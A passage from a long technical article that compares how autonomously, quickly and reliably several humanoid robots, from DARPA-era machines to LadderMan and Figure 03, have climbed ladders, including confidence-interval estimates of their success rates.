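If the person gives the "up" command once and then leaves the keyboard alone, the ascent is autonomous in the strict sense. A climb up and back down needs a second command, unless someone programs the change of direction in advance. Giving one or two commands is a much smaller role than that of DRC-Hubo's operators in 2013, who decided after each move whether the robot should continue.

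Only the robot's climb was autonomous. At the top of the ladder, an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled its upper body while it adjusted a painting, replaced a light bulb and handed over a box. A viewer could easily assume from one of these videos that the robot did this work by itself too.

For this work, Zhao and colleagues switched from the climbing policy to a two-part policy. One part controls the legs and keeps the pelvis steady, while the other makes the arms and waist follow the operator. When they tried TWIST2, an existing system for teleoperating a humanoid's whole body, the robot often lost its balance on the ladder. The G1 in these tests had no dexterous hands, which limits what an operator can do with it on the ladder.

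As of 6 June 2026, the text of the project page does not mention safety ropes. The robot may have had one, but a slack rope would not have helped it climb. The team promised to release its training code and finished models, but the page had no link to them on that date. Until the code is released, other laboratories will find it hard to check the success rates on their own ladders.

### Steering a humanoid up a ladder by hand

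In September 2026, Bushuyeu and colleagues found that learning was an easier way than teleoperation to get a humanoid up a ladder in their simulated light-bulb test.

The test has twelve parts, including positioning the stepladder and disposing of the old bulb. Operators wearing a headset controlled the robot's arms, and their leg movements guided a general-purpose controller that handled its walking and balance. They completed eight of the parts at least ten times each without breaking or dropping a bulb. They never completed any of the four that involve climbing up or down, even though the software let them continue after mistakes that would normally have ended an attempt.

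The simulated robot could stay on the ladder when the team placed it there, so the difficult part was moving between holds. The controller had to turn an operator's leg movements into stable steps on treads, which it was not built to do. A controller trained on ladders would probably have produced different results.

General AI models for robots did no better. The team gave GR00T N1.7, an NVIDIA model that takes in camera images and language, written instructions but no further training on the task. It completed none of the twelve parts and scored 0.088 out of 1 overall, about the same as the 0.086 for a program that only told the robot to hold its standing posture. The comparison with LadderMan is a little unfair, since LadderMan was trained specifically for ladders and didn't have to position one first.

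Both results suggest that a ladder climb needs a controller that has practised on ladders, whoever gives the commands.

### A general policy that also climbs ladders

LadderMan's policy can only climb. By October 2026, a team from ETH Zurich and Apple had developed a single policy that could get a G1 up a ladder, over stepping stones, onto boxes and back to its feet after a fall (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026, *Humanoid Mobility via Attention-based Contacts*). This system came too late to be a precedent for Figure's video, but it shows how quickly ladder climbing was becoming one skill among many.

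One network, the planner, uses the robot's surroundings to predict where nine parts of its body will next make contact: the hands, elbows, knees, feet and pelvis. A second network, the tracker, moves the joints to make those contacts. HRP-2's software also handled contacts before joint movements, but its team planned them before the climb, while the G1 predicts new ones 50 times a second as it moves.

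Training began with recorded human movements, including ladder climbs from an animation library. The tracker first learned to reproduce the contacts in the recordings, and the planner then learned to predict them. Finally, both trained on randomly generated terrain with no matching recordings, and successful attempts there became new training examples for the planner.

The planner chooses each contact from 187 measured points around the robot, about 10 cm apart. This is a problem on a ladder, because a thin rung can fall between two points. If the training software accepted only the nearest point as the right answer, that point could lie on the floor beneath the rung. He and colleagues instead spread the right answer over nearby points:

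*p*ᵢ = exp(−‖*h*ᵢ − *p*‖²/2σ²) / Σⱼ exp(−‖*h*ⱼ − *p*‖²/2σ²)

Here *p* is the place where the hand or foot made contact, *h*ᵢ is the position of measured point *i*, and σ is 10 cm. A point 10 cm from the contact gets about 61% as much weight as one exactly on it, and a point 30 cm away gets about 1%. Because the distance includes height, the floor far below a rung gets almost no weight.

The robot found the rungs with a lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, and built a map of the heights around it. Such maps can lose a rung when a later scan passes through the gap and hits the floor. The team added a rule that usually discards a new reading if it is more than 15 cm below a height already mapped with confidence. The robot did all its computing onboard, so unlike LadderMan, it didn't need an external graphics card.

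In the real-world demonstrations, the G1 walked to a ladder, climbed it and jumped down from the platform at the top. When a knee got stuck or the robot slipped down from a rung, it recovered and tried again to reach the platform. The recordings had no examples of these recoveries. A person set the robot's final position and the direction it should face, and the policy determined how to get there.

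He and colleagues give no success rate for real ladders, so the recoveries show only that the robot can sometimes save a climb. In simulation, practice on the random terrain raised the success rate by 54.8 percentage points on a category that combines ladders with low walls to vault over. Those tests had no sensor noise or delays, and the robot counted as successful once it was within half a metre of the goal horizontally. On a 60° ladder, half a metre horizontally corresponds to 87 cm of height, so a robot could conceivably meet that condition before finishing the climb.

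The training ladders were inclined at 50° to 65°. Much steeper ones would be difficult because the map stores only one height for each 3 cm square of ground. Rungs 25 cm apart along a 65° ladder are about 11 cm apart when seen from above, so they fall in separate squares. At 85° they are only about 2 cm apart, so neighbouring rungs can share a square, and the map then keeps just one of them.

### Hanging from bars

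A policy that works directly from the lidar's readings avoids this problem, and another ETH Zurich team used one in August 2026 to get a humanoid across monkey bars. In *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids*, Ongan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that the robot jumped up to the bars, swung along them and jumped down in 14 of 15 trials across three bar arrangements. It located the bars with a lidar on its head.

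The robot's feet have nothing to stand on, so this isn't ladder climbing, but it is relevant to the two things that make vertical ladders hard for the G1 systems. The robot could perceive bars as thin as 2 cm without a height map, and its arms carried its whole weight, which is far more than the pull calculated earlier for a vertical ladder.

The team made this possible partly by replacing the robot's hands with steel hooks, which can't turn a valve or change a light bulb at the top of a ladder. At first, the motors drew so much current during the jump up to the bar that the robot's power failed. Ongan and colleagues then added the battery's voltage drop to the simulation and penalised movements that caused too large a drop, and the failures stopped.

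Ongan and colleagues name LadderMan as the earlier humanoid that had climbed ladders using perception. No one has reported LadderMan or the October system climbing a vertical ladder, which HRP-2 and Honda's robots had done years earlier with planned motions.

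## How did Figure 03 climb, as far as Figure has said?

Zhao and colleagues published LadderMan's rewards, ladders and success rates, but Figure has published nothing comparable about its ladder climb. In January and April 2026, Figure did describe the software that normally controls Figure 03, which gives some idea of how the robot could have climbed.

### Three networks at three speeds

The January version, Helix 02, was behind the dishwasher demonstration. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* divides it into three layers that run at different speeds.

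System 2, the slowest, uses camera images and language to work out a sequence of behaviours, such as walking to the dishwasher and then opening it. It doesn't plan footsteps. It passes the current goal to System 1 as a set of numbers.

System 1 combines that goal with readings from the head cameras, palm cameras, fingertip sensors and joints. It produces a target for every joint, including those in each finger, 200 times a second.

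System 0 then sends commands to the motors 1,000 times a second so that the robot follows those targets while keeping its balance and managing its contact with its surroundings. System 0 can adjust the motors about five times before the next target arrives.

These update rates would help the robot respond to a slip on a ladder. A slip lasts at least 80 milliseconds at the speeds measured for people's feet slipping on rungs. In that time, System 1 would produce about 16 new targets and System 0 about 80 commands. To recover, the robot would still need enough time for its motors to move its limbs and something within reach to hold.

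Figure trained System 0 to copy more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion. It adapted the movements to the robot's joints and had the network follow them in over 200,000 simulated environments running in parallel. Because the network learned by copying people, engineers didn't have to design separate rewards for walking, turning, crouching and reaching. The network has 10 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code.

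Figure does not say whether any of those 1,000 hours show a person on a ladder. Even if some do, LadderMan's results with ordinary motion tracking suggest a network that copies human movement well could climb one ladder and fail on a different one.

Two of System 1's inputs look useful for climbing. A palm camera could see a rung that the robot's arm hides from its head, and the fingertip sensors, which detect forces as small as three grams, could help show that a hand had missed a rung. DRC-Hubo's operators had no such warning in 2013. Figure demonstrated these sensors on much smaller tasks, such as picking a single pill out of an organiser and pushing exactly 5 ml out of a syringe. Their sensitivity doesn't show whether the fingers can hold a 60 kg robot on a steep ladder. Figure also lists no foot sensors among the inputs, so the robot may have to judge its footing from its joints and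 the motion of its body.

### System 0 gets a view of the ground

Before the April update gave System 0 camera input, the robot walked well on flat floors, but Figure acknowledged that stairs, ramps and uneven terrain had required "hand-tuned mode switches and operator intervention".

In the updated version, a stereo model turns colour images from the head cameras into a 3D representation of the surroundings, which System 0 receives along with proprioception. Figure trained the network by reinforcement learning in simulation, on thousands of randomised terrains that included computer-generated staircases. It then ran the same network on real stairs by zero-shot transfer. According to Figure, the network needed no calibration for the setting or adjustments by an operator, and it worked in varying light. The company gives no success rate for the stairs.

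Figure called stairs "only the first use case" and expected the same approach to work for many other movements that depend on the robot's surroundings. Ladder climbing is an obvious candidate, but it would need more than new simulated terrains.

Figure hasn't specified what form the 3D representation takes, which matters because an elevation map would work well for stairs but badly for a steep ladder.

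The other difficulty is seeing the feet. On stairs, the robot can look at the next few treads before it reaches them, but on a ladder its feet use rungs that its head passed some time ago, and its own body may block the view down. Even with a clear view, it would locate rungs near its feet less precisely because they are farther from its cameras. With the illustrative camera used earlier for the G1, an error of one pixel would misplace a rung 1.5 metres away, roughly the distance from Figure 03's head to its feet, by about 11 cm. Figure 03's cameras may well be better, but the error grows with the square of the distance for any stereo camera. The robot would probably have to remember where the rungs were, or rely on their even spacing and feel for them.

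### Which part of Helix climbed the ladder?

The reports on the August video seem to disagree about what software controlled the climb. TechRepublic, citing Figure, attributes the climb to Helix, while Humanoid.guide writes that Figure has not disclosed the control stack, the programs that run between the cameras and the motors.

Both could be right. Helix is a name for several networks that Figure keeps revising, so crediting Helix doesn't show which of them ran or how Figure trained them for a ladder. Adcock's one-sentence post doesn't mention Helix, and Figure doesn't appear to have made any public statement that settles the matter. The two outlets that included ladders in the April update went beyond Figure's own account, so their reports don't settle it either.

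The most likely explanation is that Figure extended the April training from stairs to ladders, and that System 0 controlled most of the climb using the head cameras. This would fit Adcock's statement that the robot can "now" climb, which implies a new ability. LadderMan had also shown two months earlier that a humanoid trained in simulation can climb a real ladder. If this explanation is right, System 2 may have done almost nothing, because "climb the ladder" is a simple goal.

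System 1 could have played a larger part, since in Helix 02 it controls the fingers and receives images from the palms. Figure could also have trained a separate network just for this climb. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) reports a similar case, in which Figure used stunt performers' movements as references to train a new model for a stunt where most of its retired Figure 02 robots jumped into a furnace of molten steel.

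A climb by a special-purpose network could still be autonomous in the strict sense, but it would be weaker evidence for the general ability Figure says it is building, in which one system learns to move through any place made for people.

### What Figure has not published

Several basic facts about the August climb are missing, and each would change how much the video shows.

| Unpublished detail | What it would help to establish |
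|---|---|
| The ladder's inclination, rung spacing and height | How hard the hands had to pull, and how many holds had to succeed |
| The number of attempts and the success rate | Whether the clip shows a typical run or the best of many |
| What happened in any failed attempts | Whether the robot recovers, stops safely or falls |
| What the operator commanded | Whether one command started the whole climb |
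| Whether there was a safety line, and whether it was taut | Whether the robot supported all its own weight |
| Whether Figure used this ladder in training | Whether the robot could climb an unfamiliar one |

The number of attempts matters most for judging reliability. If a robot succeeds with probability *p* on each try, the chance of at least one success in *n* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A robot that succeeds only once in ten tries therefore has a 90% chance of at least one successful clip in 22 tries. Nothing indicates that Figure needed that many, but viewers couldn't tell from the video if it had.

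The term "zero-shot" makes it easy to overlook the question of what the robot trained on. Engineers could measure the real ladder, build an exact copy in simulation and train the robot on little else for the equivalent of years, and roboticists would still call the transfer to the real ladder zero-shot.

Figure's later releases don't appear to fill these gaps. They covered housework in September, the long treadmill walk in October and an apple on a table in November.

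### Figure did publish a success rate for housework

Figure reported a later test in much more detail than the climb. On September 17, nearly seven weeks after the ladder video, it introduced Helix 2.5 along with results from 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Adcock (2026) said in posts that day that the company had rented the homes, and he shared four hours of footage.

The robots completed 237 of 420 trials, or 56%, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026) ("Figure sends its robots into strangers' homes unprepared for the first time"). The evaluation was blind, which normally means the judges didn't know which model was controlling the robot.

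According to 腾讯科技's *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* ("Figure rented 30 homes and gave its robots a housework exam in each"), a robot had to put away all 13 to 15 toys to pass the living-room test. A towel had to end up fully folded in the basket. On a bed, the pillows and the duvet's corners had to be in the top third, and the duvet had to lie flat. There was no partial credit, and a trial failed if a person stepped in even once for safety.

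These rules are demanding. If tidying had the same 56% success rate as the three chores combined, and a typical trial involved 14 toys, the robot would have put away each toy successfully about 96% of the time.

In these trials, "zero-shot" meant instead that the homes and objects were new to the robots. Salvador (2026) points out in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* that Figure had already trained the robots on all three chores in other places. Figure made a separate policy for each chore from one shared base model, according to *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), an introduction to the model on a Korean forum for AI developers.

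The base model was trained on Index, Figure's large collection of data on human behaviour. To measure how much this helped, Figure trained a comparison model the same way without Index. It succeeded in 9% of trials (8% in Fox's account). With 420 trials, chance alone is unlikely to have shifted the 56% success rate by more than about five percentage points, although trials in the same home are probably not fully independent.

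Figure ran and graded the trials itself. Modern Robotics' *Leader spotlight* (2026) notes that no independent party has tested any of the company's home demonstrations. However, Figure publicized that its robots failed 183 times, which a company that only wanted to impress probably would not have done.

The 56% can't be applied to ladders, because the movements are different and Helix 2.5 may not be the version that climbed in August. Failure is also more serious on a ladder, since a fall can wreck the robot or hurt someone below, while a badly folded towel does no damage. But the same rules would work well for a ladder test: a fixed model, unfamiliar ladders, no credit for partial climbs, and a failure recorded whenever a person or a rope has to catch the robot.

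### The argument over staged demonstrations

At the TomorrowX summit on 18 November 2026, Elon Musk, whose company Tesla is developing a rival humanoid called Optimus, said that most of the demonstrations people had seen from across the field were staged. He said the robots could not carry out arbitrary tasks in unfamiliar surroundings, and gave the example of one that picks up an apple from a table but can't find it once somebody has moved the table.

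Adcock replied five days later with a 41-second video of a Figure 03 doing that task. According to 快科技's *马斯克质疑机器人全靠摆拍！对手不服气* (2026) ("Musk says robots are all staged, and a rival objects"), the robot picks up the apple on command and puts it back. Staff then move the table, and the robot walks to the new position and picks the apple up again. Adcock called this "zero shot and fully autonomous".

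The video fairly answers Musk's example, since a robot that only replayed fixed movements would have reached for the old position. It doesn't answer his wider charge. As 快科技 notes, 41 seconds of footage can't show that the robot copes with every unfamiliar place or independently confirm that it was autonomous.

Musk's suspicion has some support, because a video that Figure released in June 2026 exaggerated its robots' work for the carmaker BMW. The video showed four robots at a BMW factory, but BMW said that only one had done the work, according to 周 (2026), in *390亿美元，全球具身智能顶流Figure的三重泡沫* ("$39 billion: the triple bubble of Figure"), which summarises a profile in Forbes. Figure also had five to ten employees on site to help the filming go smoothly. BMW did confirm that Figure's robots had moved about 90,000 parts and helped to produce tens of thousands of cars.

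Musk also has a commercial interest in the argument. He promised to demonstrate Optimus within a month or two without staging or pre-programmed movements, and the same questions will apply to that demonstration.

Figure's engineers could have staged the demonstration without controlling the robot remotely. They could have picked an easy ladder and stood the robot squarely in front of it, and the robot could still have chosen every movement on the way up.

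## How do the climbs compare in autonomy, speed and reliability?

A robot can choose its own movements on a ladder that people picked to suit it, so calling a climb "autonomous" or not doesn't show which parts people handled. For each climb, the table lists the answers to the four questions about who did what, followed by the speed and the number of successes.

"Honda" in the table covers both the unnamed robot of 2015 and its successor, E2-DR, because the available details are split between them. The contest totals don't settle Team KAIST's ladder result, so the table's entry draws on *Backward Ladder Climbing Locomotion of Humanoid Robot with Gain Overriding Method*, in which Lim and Oh (2016) report a full score. That includes the fourth point, so nobody handled the robot during the climb.

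| | SCHAFT | Team KAIST | DRC-Hubo (Drexel-led team) | HRP-2 | Honda | LadderMan (Unitree G1) | Figure 03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 2013 | December 2013 | December 2013 | Papers of 2014 and 2016 | 2015–2017 | Paper of June 2026 | Video of 1 August 2026 |
| Ladder | 60°, nine rungs, no rails | 60°, nine rungs, rails | 60°, nine rungs, rails | 90°, rungs 30 cm apart | 90°, with a catwalk | 65–69°, rungs 23–26 cm apart | Short; angle unknown |
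| Who chose each movement? | Operator and software; split unknown | Software; operators probably approved steps | Planner; operators approved steps | People or a planner chose holds; software chose joint movements | Software; operator's role unknown | Policy, after an "up" or "down" command | The robot, according to Figure |
| Who located the rungs? | Unknown | Cameras helped; people's part unknown | Planner used a ladder model; its source at the trials is unknown | People supplied a model; the robot felt for contact | Laser scanners on E2-DR, reportedly | Policy, from depth images | Unknown |
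| Did the team know or alter the ladder? | Knew the type; rails removed | Knew the type | Knew the type | Knew it | Unknown | Knew one; two were new to the system | Unknown |
| Did anyone correct, hold or reset the robot? | Nobody handled it; remote corrections unknown | Nobody handled it; remote corrections unknown | Operators watched remotely but missed the bad hold | Unknown | Unknown | No corrections reported; safety rope unknown | No visible help; otherwise unknown |
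| Seconds per rung | 200 at most | 200 at most | 225 at most | Unknown | 10 | About 3.4 | Unknown |
| Successes / attempts | 1/1 | 1/1 | 0/1 | At least 1 / unknown | At least 1 / unknown | 9/10, 7/10 and 6/10 | At least 1 / unknown |
| Source of the figures | DARPA; Luo and colleagues | Lim and Oh; Luo and colleagues | Luo and colleagues | Vaillant and colleagues | Ackerman and Guizzo; Sun | Zhao and colleagues | TechRepublic |

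### How much people did

LadderMan has the strongest evidence of autonomy because its team published what the person at the keyboard could command and what sensor data the policy received. For Figure 03, the only account of how the robot was controlled comes from the company.

None of the 2013 contest climbs is known to have been strictly autonomous. KAIST may have come closest, since its software generated the whole-body motion, moving one limb at a time. Lim and Oh describe several vision methods for coping with the contest's restrictions, so cameras helped with the ladder, but it is unclear whether software or a person identified the rungs in the images.

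People could also help before the clock started. Ackerman reports in *DARPA Robotics Challenge Trials* that some teams used tape measures during set-up to put their robots in an exact starting position, but he doesn't say whether any did so at the ladder. If a team did, its robot had human help locating the rungs.

Honda's climbs are the hardest to classify. *Stable Vertical Ladder Climbing with Rung Recognition for a Four-limbed Robot* reports a claim that E2-DR could recognise a ladder from laser measurements with "relatively high precision", but adds that the sensors needed proper calibration and that Honda gave no figures for their accuracy. E2-DR may therefore have located its own rungs years before the G1 did, but the evidence is weak without those figures.

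### Converting the times

The speeds come from three kinds of source: a contest's time limit, a reported rate and a timed climb.

- **SCHAFT and KAIST:** 30 minutes × 60 ÷ 9 rungs = at most 200 seconds per rung.
- **DRC-Hubo:** 30 minutes × 60 ÷ 8 rungs = at most 225 seconds per rung.
- **Honda:** Sun's 2018 thesis gives 10 seconds per rung directly, so there is nothing to convert.
- **LadderMan:** 19.3 seconds ÷ 6 rungs (three up and three down) = 3.2 seconds per rung in the side-by-side comparison with a person. The average over all three ladders was 3.4.

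Honda's robot climbed a much steeper ladder than LadderMan and took about three times as long per rung. Based on these figures, LadderMan was at most 59 times as fast as KAIST's robot.

Figure 03 has no entry because the clip's length and the number of rungs are unknown. The reports also don't establish that the footage is continuous and runs at normal speed, so any time measured from it could reflect editing as well as the robot's speed.

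If Figure confirmed both, anyone could time the climb. The clock should start when one foot takes weight on a rung and stop when the same foot takes weight on a higher one. Dividing that time by the number of rungs climbed gives the seconds per rung. Using the same foot matters on a short ladder, where counting half a step too many could change the answer by a sixth or more.

DRC-Hubo's correction lasts fourteen seconds in the video of its dry run, but it took longer if the team sped up the footage.

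### Why the speeds aren't directly comparable

The difference in ladder angle probably distorts the comparison between Honda's robot and LadderMan the most. A vertical ladder puts much more load on the hands, which makes it more important to check each hold. No simple formula converts a speed at one angle into a speed at another, so the G1's 3.4 seconds against 10 for Honda's robot doesn't show that the G1 would be faster on Honda's ladder, which it might not be able to climb at all.

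The speed comparison also depends on the number of limb movements per rung. If SCHAFT's and KAIST's robots both took the full 30 minutes, each would have averaged 200 seconds per rung. But SCHAFT's robot made about 18 limb placements and KAIST's about 36, so they would have averaged about 100 and 50 seconds per placement, respectively.

A robot can also save time by moving two limbs together. Ackerman and Guizzo wrote that Honda's robot went up "fairly briskly" in 2015, and that the company was working on faster climbing gaits called trotting and pacing. In four-legged animals, these gaits move the legs in pairs. It is unclear whether Honda's robot used one of these gaits for its 10-second time. If it did, it gained some of its speed by keeping fewer limbs on the ladder.

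### Bigger robots on bigger steps

SCHAFT's robot was 1.48 metres tall and weighed 95 kilograms, according to Vision Systems Design, while DRC-Hubo was 1.43 metres tall and weighed 54 kilograms, according to New Atlas. With the same proportions and posture, the heavier robot would need about 1.8 times as much force at the hands on a steep ladder. In its climb, however, SCHAFT's robot used only its feet, so it needed no force at the hands.

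The gaps between rungs were more similar relative to the robots' heights, so the G1's ladders were not unusually demanding for its small size. Their gaps were 18% to 20% of the G1's height, and the gaps on HRP-2's ladders were about 19% of its height. If the DARPA ladder's ninth rung was at the top of the ladder, the rungs were about 31 cm apart along the slope, which is 21% of the height of SCHAFT's robot and 22% of DRC-Hubo's.

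Large bodies also tend to move more slowly. For two machines of the same shape moving under gravity, the time a similar movement takes grows with the square root of their height. Figure 03 is 1.68 metres tall and the G1 is 1.3, so Figure 03 would need √(1.68 ÷ 1.3) ≈ 1.14 times as long. LadderMan's 3.4 seconds per rung would become about 3.9 on a proportionally larger ladder. This correction is rough, since motor strength and control software also affect speed, but it suggests that a small difference in speed between the two robots would mean little.

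### Delays and pauses

DARPA's poor connection slowed the robots in 2013, but transmission alone probably explains only a small part of the time. Suppose the operators waited for one 30-kilobyte picture before each of KAIST's 36 placements. In the worst periods, each picture took 2.4 seconds to send, plus half a second of delay:

36 × (2.4 + 0.5) ≈ 104 seconds

That is under two minutes of the 30 allowed. Even five pictures per placement would take only about seven and a half minutes.

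Deciding what to do could take much longer. Ackerman describes spectators cheering when a robot such as THOR, another entrant, took a step after five or ten minutes. A single five-minute pause adds 33 seconds per rung to the average for a nine-rung climb, almost ten times LadderMan's time per rung. The contest times therefore depend on the robot, its operators and the connection between them. They are suitable for judging how quickly a task such as closing a valve gets done, but poor for comparing how fast the robots can move.

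LadderMan had no such pauses, because nobody had to approve its steps. Some of its advantage in speed is really an advantage in autonomy.

### Getting on and off

A robot's average time per rung falls on a longer ladder because the time it takes to mount is spread over more rungs. A robot that needs six seconds to mount and three for each rung averages five seconds per rung on a three-rung ladder but 3.6 on a ten-rung one. A robot filmed on a short ladder could therefore look slower than it would on a tall one.

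The times in the table also cover different parts of the task. If a team at the DARPA trials used ten of its 30 minutes before its robot left the ground, the upper limit for climbing nine rungs would fall from 200 seconds per rung to 133. LadderMan's 19.3 seconds include the change of direction and the climb down. Honda's 10 seconds per rung may not include the step between the ladder and the catwalk.

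### What nine successes out of ten can show

LadderMan is the only system in the table with enough counted attempts to give a useful estimate of reliability, though ten attempts still leave a wide range of possible success rates.

A 95% confidence interval expresses that range. The standard exact method finds the lowest success rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result, and the highest. For nine successes in ten, the lower limit is the rate *p* at which a robot would have only a 2.5% chance of doing that well or better:

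10*p*⁹(1 − *p*) + *p*¹⁰ = 0.025

The first term is the chance of exactly nine successes and the second is the chance of ten. Solving for *p* gives about 0.55. The upper limit is the success rate at which the chance of nine or fewer successes is 2.5%, so 1 − *p*¹⁰ = 0.025 and *p* is about 0.997.

| LadderMan's result | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ladder A, 9/10 | 90% | 55% to nearly 100% |
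| Ladder C, 7/10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| Ladder B, 6/10 | 60% | 26% to 88% |
| All three, 22/30 | 73% | 54% to 88% |

On Ladder A, the robot's true failure rate could be anywhere from almost zero to almost half. The intervals also overlap heavily. The robot succeeded in 15 of the 20 climbs on Ladders A and B, nine on one and six on the other. If the two ladders were equally hard, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

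The combined figure is more precise, but it applies to an equal mix of these three ladders, including the one on which the team recorded its human climber. It is weak evidence of performance on another ladder that a customer might own.

These intervals assume that every climb on a ladder had the same chance of success and that one result didn't affect another. Zhao and colleagues varied the starting poses, which is better than using one rehearsed start, but ten climbs could still share a fault, such as a slightly misaligned camera. The true uncertainty would then be greater.

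### One attempt, or one published attempt

SCHAFT and KAIST each succeeded in their only attempt, which puts the one-sided 95% lower limit on their success rates at just 5%, because a robot that succeeds 5% of the time has a 5% chance of succeeding on its first try. The Drexel-led team's robot fell on its only attempt, and by the same reasoning the upper limit on its success rate is 95%. The two Hubos could therefore have been equally reliable, even though KAIST's succeeded and the Drexel-led team's fell.

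Even the 5% limit needs a known number of attempts, which Figure hasn't given. If a robot succeeds 20% of the time, its chance of at least one success in ten tries is:

1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 89%

A robot that succeeds 90% of the time is 4.5 times as likely to succeed on a single scheduled attempt as one that succeeds 20% of the time, so a success is some evidence of reliability. If each team can make ten attempts and post one that worked, the better robot is almost certain to produce a video, but the worse one also has an 89% chance. The better robot is then only about 1.1 times as likely to have one, so the video is almost no evidence of reliability.

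### Does one success still count?

A video can still show that a feat is possible. If the footage is genuine and no taut rope held the robot up, Figure 03 has the reach, strength and balance to climb that ladder, even if it failed many times off camera. The same reasoning applies to HRP-2 and Honda's robots, whose success rates are also missing. For an engineer deciding whether a design could ever work, one success may be the most important result.

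The proof extends only to what the camera can show. For autonomy, the video adds little to Adcock's word.

A defender of the video could also fairly object that DARPA's judges saw each robot try the ladder only once. The contest involved selection too. If sixteen robots each had only a 10% chance of reaching the top, at least one would do so 81% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁶), so picking out the winner afterwards exaggerates its reliability. Ackerman attributes some of the better performances to teams practising the tasks many times beforehand, and he notes that even successful robots often barely succeeded.

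Still, one scheduled attempt before an audience is better evidence than one video that a company chose to post. The robots also had to work outside their teams' laboratories, which can be hard. In an earlier DARPA programme on legged robots, behaviours that worked perfectly in the teams' own laboratories often failed on a supposedly identical set-up at DARPA's test site.

RoboCup (2026), whose rescue league tests robots on standard obstacles, sets time limits long enough for a capable robot to repeat a task a statistically significant number of times. The limit for mobility tasks is ten minutes. LadderMan takes 19.3 seconds to climb up three rungs and back down, so it could make 31 round trips in that time if it needed no rests or resets. If all 31 succeeded, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate would be about 91%.

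Raising that limit to 95% would take 59 straight successes, or about 19 minutes of climbing at LadderMan's pace. In 2013, DARPA allowed 30 minutes per attempt, so 59 attempts could have taken more than 29 hours.
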